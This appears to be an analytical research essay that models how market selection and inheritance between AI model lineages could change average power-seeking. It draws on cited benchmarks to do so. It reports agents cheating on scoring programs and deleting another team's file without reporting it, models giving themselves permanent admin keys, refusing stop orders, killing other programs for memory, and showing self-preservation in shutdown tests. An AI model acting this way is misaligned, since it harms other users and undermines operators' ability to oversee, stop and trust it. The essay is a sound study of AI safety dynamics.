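The upper limit of 0.0118 on the example's selection term relied on the fact that a correlation lies between −1 and 1. To see why it must, rescale the scores and the growth factors so that each has a variance of 1. The variance of the difference between the two rescaled quantities is then 2 − 2 × their correlation. Since a variance cannot be negative, the correlation cannot exceed 1, and the same argument applied to their sum shows that it cannot be below −1. The selection term therefore obeys

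size of S ≤ spread of z × spread of w / mean w

In the example, selection reaches 0.0093, which is 79% of the ceiling. It would reach the ceiling only if the four lineages fell on a straight line when plotted by growth and score.

*Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* (García-Pintos, 2024) derives the continuous-time form of this limit and obtains Fisher's theorem as a special case. When the trait is fitness itself, its correlation with fitness is exactly 1, so average fitness changes at the limiting speed. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (2022) measures a trait's change in units of the trait's spread. In those units, the example's average score changes by 0.088 per generation, against a limit of 0.112.

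The download figures for Qwen and its eight rivals give a rough upper limit on how far selection could move the average score in a real market. Growth factors of 1.76 and 1.16, weighted by the starting shares, have a spread equal to 19% of their mean. If scores in that market varied as much as in the invented example, selection could have moved the average by at most 0.02 over those two months. This limit is probably too low, because treating eight developers as a single group hides the differences between them.

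If the spread of scores were only 0.02, the same market could have moved the average by no more than 0.004. When lineages hardly differ in power-seeking, selection can change the average very little, however strong the competition for customers.

The limit applies only to change caused by selection. García-Pintos gives a second version for populations with mutation, which adds a term for how far mutation alone would shift the average. For AI, the equivalent of mutation is a change in training, and a developer with a large market share could move the average score by several hundredths in a single release.

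### Projecting the example

Each lineage's share is easy to forecast if the four growth factors never change and every successor copies its predecessor's score. After *t* generations, each lineage's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by *w* raised to the power *t*.

| Generation | Mean score | D's share | Mean growth factor | Selection term for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
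| 0 | 0.13 | 10% | 1.12 | 0.0093 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 27% | 1.20 | 0.0139 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 51% | 1.28 | 0.0140 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 86% | 1.37 | 0.0054 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 97% | 1.39 | 0.0013 |

The average doubles in ten generations and then approaches 0.40, D's score. It can't pass 0.40 because no lineage scores higher and copying creates nothing new.

Selection speeds up before it slows down. The selection term peaks at 0.0147 in the eighth and ninth generations, well above its starting value and above the initial ceiling of 0.0118. The ceiling also rises, to about 0.0155 by the tenth generation, because the population is most varied when D and its rivals hold similar shares. In Grafen's simulations, the variance likewise grows as a favoured gene approaches half the population and shrinks afterwards. An early measurement can therefore underestimate how fast selection will act later.

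The correction of 0.01 per generation was just enough to cancel selection in the first generation. If developers keep applying it to every successor, with zero as the floor, the average still climbs to 0.18 around the sixteenth generation, because selection gets stronger while the correction stays the same size. The correction outweighs selection only once D has taken most of the market, and the average then falls to 0.10 by the thirtieth generation.

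The slowdown at the end occurs because once D holds nearly all use, there is almost no variance left in growth or score for selection to act on. The exact shape of the slowdown depends on the initial variation. Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, found that mean fitness follows a power law in time when selection works only on existing variation. In models where very frequent, very small mutations keep renewing the variation, fitness instead rises at a constant speed.

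### From generations to years

Alibaba released Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 an average of eight and a half months apart. At that pace, ten generations take about seven years and twenty take about fourteen. If companies replaced their models every three months, ten generations would take two and a half years.

Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much shorter eventually. He argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than absolute time, that several AI generations could pass in minutes, and that millions or billions could pass within a human lifetime. It would be a mistake to multiply the selection term by numbers like these.

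A growth factor is a rate per generation, so it changes when the length of a generation changes. Suppose D's use grows by 40% a year and its developers switch from yearly releases to one every six months. If its customers and computing power keep growing as before, D grows by 18% per generation. If the other lineages make the same switch, the average score rises by about 0.0045 in the first half-year and 0.0048 in the second, for the same total of 0.0093 over the year. With perfect copying, selection between lineages depends only on the gap in growth per year, not on the number of releases.

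For the example to run through ten generations in an hour, D's use would have to grow 29-fold in that hour while A's stayed the same. With a fixed stock of chips, D's share of the world's AI computing power would have to rise from a tenth to half. That is possible only if something can reassign computing power that quickly, but contracts, data centres and customers' habits mostly change over months or years.

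Short generations can still speed up the transmission term, because each new version is an opportunity for the score to change, by accident or by design. They can also widen differences in growth between lineages if customers switch to the newest model. Hendrycks is right that AI could evolve far faster than animals. But the speed of selection depends on how fast use can move from one lineage to another, so slower releases would slow selection only if they slowed that movement.

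### What would break the projection

Growth factors are unlikely to stay fixed for long. If D's growth factor dropped to 1.1 after the fifth generation, perhaps because customers had come to distrust it, the average score would be 0.18 in the tenth generation instead of 0.26. Rivals might also copy whatever made D successful. If all four lineages grew equally fast from the fifth generation on, the average would stay at 0.19 even though the lineages still had very different scores.

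Selection can also remove the differences in growth by itself. Grafen simulates the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. Hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they mostly meet other hawks. With his numbers, the two types do equally well when each makes up half the population, and selection stops there. Power-seeking among AI agents might work in a similar way, with a pushy agent gaining a lot among accommodating ones and much less among other pushy ones. The average score would then settle at an intermediate value, well below the highest.

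New variants are a bigger problem for the forecast, because they can take the average score outside the original range. Suppose a fifth lineage appears in the tenth generation with 1% of use and a growth factor of 1.6. Mean growth then follows the same path whatever the new lineage scores. If it scores 0.80, the average reaches 0.48 by the thirtieth generation, above the supposed limit of 0.40, and keeps rising towards 0.80. If it scores 0.02, the average is 0.31 by then and falling.

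In biology, mutations are usually small and most of them lower fitness, so a projection from existing variation can stay accurate for a while. Harris argues that AI systems that design their own successors would be very different, since one redesign could produce a system that has little in common with its parent. Fisher's theorem then no longer guarantees even that fitness will grow, and in one of Harris's simplest examples, where each AI designs a single successor, fitness can fall to zero.

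## How much AI lineages differ in power-seeking

The spread of lineages' scores limits how far selection can move average power-seeking. The four-lineage example used an invented spread of 0.105. Tests of real models give spreads from about 0.02 to 0.25, and both ends of that range come from the same seven models in the same experiment. The spread therefore depends at least as much on what a test counts as power-seeking as on which models it covers.

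### Cheating rates in the Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that span 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring program, meets the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

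OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% each, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, four models with public weights in 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Twelve of the twenty scores, including both extremes, have a standard deviation of 0.20 if each model counts equally. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the models that cheated least is uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

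Cheating is only a proxy for power-seeking. An agent that tampers with a scorer gets a passing mark, but usually no lasting resources, access or influence. A low cheating rate can also have a mundane cause. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found that xAI's Grok 4 Fast hardly ever cheated because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, and none of its 1,576 commands touched the test files. Cheating is still relevant, though. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

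### Taking resources and refusing to stop

The *SysAdmin* benchmark comes much closer to measuring *z*. Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server and gave each a run of ten jobs, such as configuring remote logins. An action counted as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required. For example, a model might set up the logins correctly but also give itself a permanent key to the administrator's account. Each model did ten runs under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An automated judge flagged 51 of the tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40.

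| Model | Power-seeking rate, corrected for the judge's errors | Judge's average score for cheating | Judge's average score for resisting a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
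| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

The power-seeking rates have a standard deviation of only 0.0175. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro it would be 0.005, and Azarm and colleagues attribute part of that model's score to hallucination. The model could see the names of later jobs in the queue, guessed what they required, and started on them unprompted. Among the other models, the difference between 0.28% and 1.54% is about one task in 400 versus six in 400, which could plausibly be due to chance.

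Across the seven models, the correlation between cheating score and rate of power-seeking is −0.25. GPT-5 mini had the highest cheating score but the second-lowest rate of power-seeking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking but the second-lowest cheating score. Seven models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but the result doesn't support using a cheating rate as a stand-in for *z*.

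Azarm and colleagues scored resistance to a stop order separately from power-seeking. During a run, the model received a message with the correct security code ordering it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast showed no resistance. The spread on this measure is 0.25, about fourteen times the spread in power-seeking.

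The most that selection could move the average depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. If growth factors varied as much as in the Qwen download figures, selection could move the average in one step by at most 0.003 with a spread of 0.0175, or at most nearly 0.05 with a spread of 0.25.

The larger number probably overstates the differences in power-seeking. Claude's stated reason for refusing was that the order looked like a social-engineering attempt because it arrived as a user message rather than a system message. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Refusing an order because it might be forged is different from trying to keep access, although both create the same problem for an operator who urgently needs to stop the model.

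A 2025 comparison of 16 major models in shutdown scenarios is also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models showed self-preserving behaviour, but that each scenario offered two options and only the harmful one preserved the model's goal. The models might just have been solving the problem they were given. The scenarios were also all acute crises, so they could not reveal a model that quietly gathers resources over a long period.

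*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the differences are real. Its 29 tests scored 13 models on misaligned motives (including power-seeking and self-preservation), harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. The product of the three scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 longer simulated cases. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar capability. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro was short of memory on a shared computer and killed other programs to free some for its own task, though its instructions had listed direct shutdowns among the usual ways to compete for resources.

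So the differences between models persist across different kinds of tests, and capability alone does not explain them. But the combined score measures several things besides power-seeking, and a model can score higher just by being better at avoiding detection.

### Differences between lineages, versions and settings

Two test scores can differ because they come from different lineages, from different versions within one lineage, or from the same model run under different settings. Selection can produce lasting change only if successors inherit the differences it acts on.

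Settings can greatly change how often a model seeks power. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged 100% of its runs, compared with the model's usual 5.56% of tasks. Milder changes had much less effect. The average flagged rate ranged only from 1.00% to 2.14% across the four ordinary sets of instructions, which varied a threat of termination and a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Task difficulty mattered more than these milder changes. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks when they needed 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% when they finished within five.

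In other tests, ordinary changes of wording had larger effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it increased cheating in four models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) threatened models with shutdown and added text that stressed the importance of the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests. Each addition increased risky choices in every model tested. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen models showed stronger misaligned motives with extended reasoning switched on.

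One can't calculate how much lineages differ in power-seeking by pooling scores from different studies. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) makes this point about earlier work, which found low rates in realistic conditions and high sensitivity to prompts that encourage agency, but measured different behaviours and counted them differently.

A difference in power-seeking that comes from a prompt disappears from the population when the prompt is no longer used. But a company that upgrades its model and keeps the old prompt passes the difference on to the new model.

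Bad behaviour can also spread without any lineage growing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, but the rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had passed. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen cheating cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. Such imitation could raise the average score while every lineage kept the same share of the population, so the selection term would not include it.

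Evidence on how much versions within a lineage differ is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cyber tests, with 475 runs per model. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, differences small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%, which is 3.6 percentage points below the OpenAI average, a gap of a little over two standard errors. These rates suggest a modest difference between lineages and almost none between versions.

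The Gray Swan results look quite different. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. For ten of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about 56% of the variance in cheating rates is between developers and 44% is between models from the same developer. Nearly all of the 44% comes from Google, mainly because of Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model belongs to Google's line of smaller, faster models, so it may not be an ancestor of the Gemini 4 models. An analyst could reasonably treat it as a separate lineage.

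When customers move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the average cheating rate falls. But if the whole Claude family counts as one lineage, this fall is part of the transmission term, because Claude's score has changed and its share may not have. The news site CyberScoop reported that researchers at the UK institute found no link between cheating and capability, and that they suspect training and alignment techniques cause the differences. If they are right, whether a difference lasts depends on whether the developer uses the same techniques for the next model.

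### Weighting by use and descent

Gray Swan's benchmark lists 20 models without weighting them by use, but selection depends on variance weighted by use. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were the only two models in use. If each had half of all use, the spread of their cheating rates would be 0.31. If Flash had only 1%, the spread would be 0.06, even though the gap between the two rates would be the same. A model with an alarming score that hardly anyone uses therefore contributes little to the speed of selection until its share of use grows.

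A count of models can also overstate diversity because many models share an ancestor. Huang and colleagues' 13 models come from eight developers, and five of the models are versions of Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that most new derivatives of open models also come from Qwen. If twenty companies fine-tune the same base model and barely change its power-seeking, their products have nearly the same *z*, and competition among them can hardly change the average *z*.

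Models that share a base are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, twenty of them provide about as much information about average power-seeking across all possible bases as 1.2 unrelated models would (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8)). The 0.8 is an assumption, and fine-tuning can change behaviour more than that correlation implies. A fine-tune that removes safety training, and whose successors also lack it, should count as a separate lineage.

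### What diversity does

A variance is never negative, so the slope of growth on score alone determines the direction of selection, while the variance of the scores affects only its speed. In the four-lineage example, the slope is 0.94 and selection raises the average score by 0.0093. If every lineage's score moved halfway to the mean and the slope stayed the same, selection would raise the average by only 0.0023, a quarter as much. (If the growth factors did not respond to the change in scores, the effect would be half as large, 0.0046.)

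If the market instead penalised power-seeking just as strongly, with a slope of −0.94, selection would lower average power-seeking by 0.0093 with the original spread and by 0.0023 with the narrower one. Diversity therefore strengthens selection against power-seeking as much as selection for it. Making lineages more alike would be useful if customers reward overstepping, but if they punish it, the change would slow the decline in power-seeking. Whether customers reward or punish overstepping is a separate empirical question.

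Diversity among lineages also determines how far selection can shift a trait's average without new variants. If every lineage cheated in 30% of runs, customers could not reduce cheating by switching. With GPT-6.2 Astra on the market, they could in principle bring the average down to about 1% by switching to it.

Variation also matters, according to Hendrycks, because it makes failures less correlated, just as one disease is less likely to destroy a whole field of mixed seed. He expects this to make the AI population more resilient and so help it propagate. This is worrying if the population is power-seeking, because a resilient population is also hard to shut down. But people who rely on AI also benefit if their systems don't all fail at once.

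Suppose, for illustration, that each lineage has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If one lineage handles all AI use, there is a 5% chance that all of it fails. With ten unrelated lineages of equal size, the expected share of use that fails is still 5%, and the chance that all ten fail is practically zero. However, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 40%.

For outages or bad advice, occasional small failures are much better than a rare total one. Power-seeking is a harder case. If a single lineage out of control could do irreversible harm, the 40% matters most, but if the other nine could contain it, diversity is still an advantage. The benefit of diversity also shrinks if the lineages aren't independent. Twenty products built on one base model share its flaws, and contact between agents can make their failures coincide. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44%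 of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Lineages that fail for different reasons but have similar scores should provide much of the protection without the faster selection, because selection requires differences in score. In the *SysAdmin* tests, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a power-seeking rate of 0.78%, but Grok 4 often resisted the stop order and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Ten unrelated lineages that all scored around 0.01 would be unlikely to fail together, and selection among them could hardly change their average score.

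## How far a successor model resembles its predecessor

Heritability, *h*, is the slope when successors' scores are regressed on their predecessors' scores. It determines how much of selection's effect on average behaviour lasts. Nobody appears to have measured it for power-seeking. Experiments on other traits suggest values from about 0 to above 1, depending largely on what developers reuse when they build the next model.

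### The breeder's equation

Write the line as

z′ = a + h × z + e

where *a* is the same for every lineage and *e* is the scatter, each successor's distance from the line. Now take the version of the Price equation that puts successors' scores in the covariance:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z′) / mean w + E(Δz)

A constant has no covariance with growth. If the scatter has none either, Cov(w, z′) equals h × Cov(w, z), and the first term becomes h × S. If successors would score the same as their predecessors on average without selection, E(Δz) is zero. What remains is the breeder's equation:

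response = h × S

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists it among several theorems of evolution that follow from Price's. An *h* of 0.5 halves the response in the four-lineage example, to 0.0046. Lineage D scores 0.27 above the average, but its successor would score 0.135 above it.

The loss compounds. With *h* at 0.5, the gaps between lineages halve in every generation, and selection soon has little left to act on. With the example's growth factors held fixed and no new differences arising, the results are:

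| *h* | Rise in the first generation | Average score after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0093 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.0084 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.13 |

A modest shortfall in inheritance matters much more over ten generations than over one. Training could keep creating new differences between lineages, as mutation does in animals, but that would prolong selection on power-seeking only if growth correlated with the new scores. If lineage D grows because of its brand or its distribution deals, it will keep growing whatever its successors score.

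Heritability measures whether differences between lineages last, not whether scores stay the same. If every developer's next model scored 0.05 lower than its predecessor, *h* would be 1 even though every score had changed. *h* would be 0 if developers instead trained every successor to score exactly 0.10, even though lineage B's score would stay at 0.10.

### Shared weights and fine-tuning

Copying the weights is the surest way to pass on a trait. An exact copy running under the same instructions has the same score, so *h* is 1. If developers train the copy further, the resemblance depends on how much the training changes it.

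*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence that related models resemble each other in a harmless behaviour. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models'. Models from the same family shared particular rare answers. Of the 93 models with relatives in the test, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected from their general tendency to give unusual answers.

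But a shared base does not guarantee that a successor will closely resemble its predecessor. DeepSeek's v3.2 was made by further training v3-0324, yet it scored 3.23 bits against its predecessor's 1.61, meaning that its answers were on average about a third as likely among other models. The two models' most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Later training can even counteract changes in the base. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that newer base models in the Qwen family behaved more like people, but the gap opened by later training also grew.

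Hugging Face data on model families cover far more models but include only their descriptions. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs and the listed task changed in 23% of pairs. They also found that 84% of the licence changes moved in one direction along a single ordering of licences, roughly from restrictive to permissive, and 95% of the task changes did so along an ordering of tasks.

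Suppose for simplicity that half of all parent models have a restrictive licence, half have a permissive one, and 15% of children switch. If the switches go equally in both directions, *h* is 0.7 and the permissive share stays at 50%. If they all go from restrictive to permissive, *h* is still 0.7, but the permissive share rises to 65%. Change in a consistent direction therefore adds to the transmission term without necessarily lowering heritability. For the same reason, the finding that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent doesn't imply a low *h*, because a change that all the children share shifts the line without making it flatter.

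These figures say nothing directly about behaviour, though, since a fine-tune can keep its parent's licence and lose its safety training.

### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Developers can also train a new model on text that an older one wrote, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If the text openly displays a trait, the new model can imitate it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can even pass through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

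van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for one animal or a tendency to misbehave, and had it write something unrelated, such as number sequences, computer code or reasoning. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. A control student learned from a teacher without the trait. The first student tended to pick up the trait and the control did not.

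When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment, the effect reappeared but varied a lot. In a test with politicians, a Qwen2.5 student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Effects were smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students named the teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did.

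The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tie the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions. One student model trained with Qwen's default instructions chose the wolf in 50% of answers when given those instructions and in 20% when told it was ChatGPT. The paper's title goes too far, though, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a trait while training all the weights of a small model.

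Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring *h* in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, which follows a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Only the original teacher received text about owls. Each later model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on number sequences from the model before it. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The base model without fine-tuning mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

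Comparing each generation with the base gives a rough two-point slope. The gap between teacher and base was 1.00 and shrank to 0.556 in the next generation, so *h* was about 0.56 for the first step. It averaged about 0.90 over the next nine steps. These values are probably higher than a typical lineage's, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages for their teachers' high output of usable number sequences. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly all of its output, and the preference disappeared. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of usable output ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Two models with the same score can therefore pass on very different amounts of a trait, which adds scatter around the line.

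A behavioural test can also miss inheritance. With the default instructions removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the original teachers. When Vo and colleagues added a tenth-generation model's shift to the untouched base model, it started mentioning owls without the instructions. A power-seeking test run in one setting might likewise give an *h* of 0 for a tendency that reappears in another.

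Power-seeking would probably be visible in much of a model's ordinary output, such as records of it carrying out tasks. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to that situation. Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, sycophancy and contempt for people, and trained each new model on text the previous one had written, without filtering out the trait.

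When every round started from a fresh copy of the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive style lasted for 20 rounds, which implies an *h* close to 1. Increases were rare and fragile. In one set of experiments where models learned from freely written documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase. In another, adding two examples to an initial set of 24 turned a strong increase in superstitious optimism into a collapse.

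The exception was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the latest weights instead of starting afresh. Superstitious optimism and the mystical style then grew from round to round, in some runs to an extreme. Relative to a lineage without the trait, this means *h* is above 1, because successors differ from that lineage more than their predecessors did. An *h* of 1.2 would raise the response in the four-lineage example from 0.0093 to 0.0111. Companies that keep updating one model on users' preferences do something somewhat similar, although their users won't necessarily prefer whatever the latest model does.

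A single slope can also mislead, because the fraction of a trait that is passed on may depend on how extreme the predecessor is. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal of harmful requests passed to students trained only on its harmless answers. For Llama-2, the ratio was close to zero until the teacher was badly compromised, and then 0.25 to 0.32. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.32 to 0.61 as the teacher got worse. If power-seeking followed the Llama-2 pattern, small differences between lineages would almost vanish in the next generation, while large ones would partly survive. An *h* measured among ordinary models would then be too low for an extreme one.

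### Teachers and students with different bases

A new model often starts from new weights. According to Vo and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from a teacher model to a student only if the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly, and most attempts across different models failed. One reason to expect this is a proof that, if both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher. The proof doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

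*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with a skill, counting letters. Training a student model on a good letter-counter's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting score by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%, when both models had the same base. A student built on a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues tested the limit more carefully, with small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every control student was:

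| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models did occur, but it was usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability. When number sequences are the only channel, *h* between different base models is probably close to zero.

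The result changes when the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Developers commonly train small models from larger ones this way, because probabilities carry more information than finished text. In these tests, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when teacher and student were the same model. A preference for bears passed between different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, in 26 of 30 pairings.

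More data can also help a trait pass between model families. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that researchers instructed to identify as another model. They removed every mention of the name from the training data, but after training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked "GPT" first as its own identity. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly. Starting from a new base model should lower *h*, but a developer can't count on it to remove a trait.

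### Reused rewards, data and methods

A developer can recreate an old model's habits without its weights or text by reusing the rewards that produced them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Much of the later increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

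The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the text it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Goblins became more common again in that model, though it never had the Nerdy personality. Overlapping development can thus carry a trait into one more generation after engineers have found its cause. This case doesn't show that *h* is high, however, because it covers a single lineage and *h* depends on how successors differ between lineages.

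Reused data can pass a habit from one model to later ones. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) attributes reasoning models' habit of writing "wait" before reconsidering an answer mostly to training data and other models' written reasoning, rather than to reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward.

Methods can raise or lower *h*. A company that keeps its own recipe for safety training will tend to produce a next model that resembles its last, which raises *h*. But if every company adopts the same recipe, successors become alike whatever their predecessors were like, which lowers it. A common method can have a strong effect. In Parikh's tests on models with published training stages, fine-tuning OLMo 3.1 on example answers raised its agreement with other models' most common answer from 23% to 54%, though the base model had already leaned towards those answers.

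Both patterns may be present in the wider market. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) found that model families form distinct clusters by behaviour, but that the distances between them have shrunk over time. This is consistent with an *h* between 0 and 1, although similar customers and training data could also bring families closer together.

### One behaviour across successive releases

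Running the same test on many predecessors and their successors would estimate *h* directly. Parikh comes closest to this, but he measured how conventional models' answers are, which has nothing to do with power. Answers became more conventional over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, while those of several fifth-generation Claude models became less so. Once he separated small models from large ones, he found no clear trend across the six main lineages.

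His published scores give a crude estimate of 0.01 for the slope *h*, based on seven predecessor–successor pairs: five from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, and one each from the Fable and Sonnet models. The standard error is about 0.5, so the true value could easily be 0 or 0.9. All seven pairs come from one company, so the estimate leaves out the differences between companies that matter most for selection. If *h* were 0.5, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 77 pairs.

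No study appears to have measured how far successor models resemble their predecessors in power-seeking. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how models behave under pressure, lists tracking successive releases as future work. Its results also suggest caution about using an *h* estimated from another measure of good behaviour, because self-preservation was the only one of its 37 behaviours that ran against the general pattern of models scoring well or badly overall.

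Noisy tests would make the estimate of *h* too low. In the *SysAdmin* benchmark, chance alone would produce about three quarters of the variance in power-seeking rates among the six models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those six were the predecessors, even perfect inheritance would give a slope of only about a quarter. A low measured *h* is therefore weak evidence of low inheritance unless the test reliably distinguishes the predecessors.

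### Borrowing between lineages

All of this treats each model as having one main predecessor. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks that mainly compares AI development to animal domestication, Boudry and Friederich point out that companies often build products by combining features from several earlier ones, including competitors'. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, and it is common among bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another. Boudry and Friederich expect it to be especially common in AI, where some companies publish their models. They argue that as innovations spread across lineages, descent becomes tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

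Selection between lineages has a weaker effect when successors only partly resemble their predecessors. Suppose each successor in the four-lineage example takes 80% of its score from its own predecessor and 20% from the market average. Then *h* is 0.8, the response to selection falls from 0.0093 to 0.0074, and the lineages' scores grow more alike with every generation.

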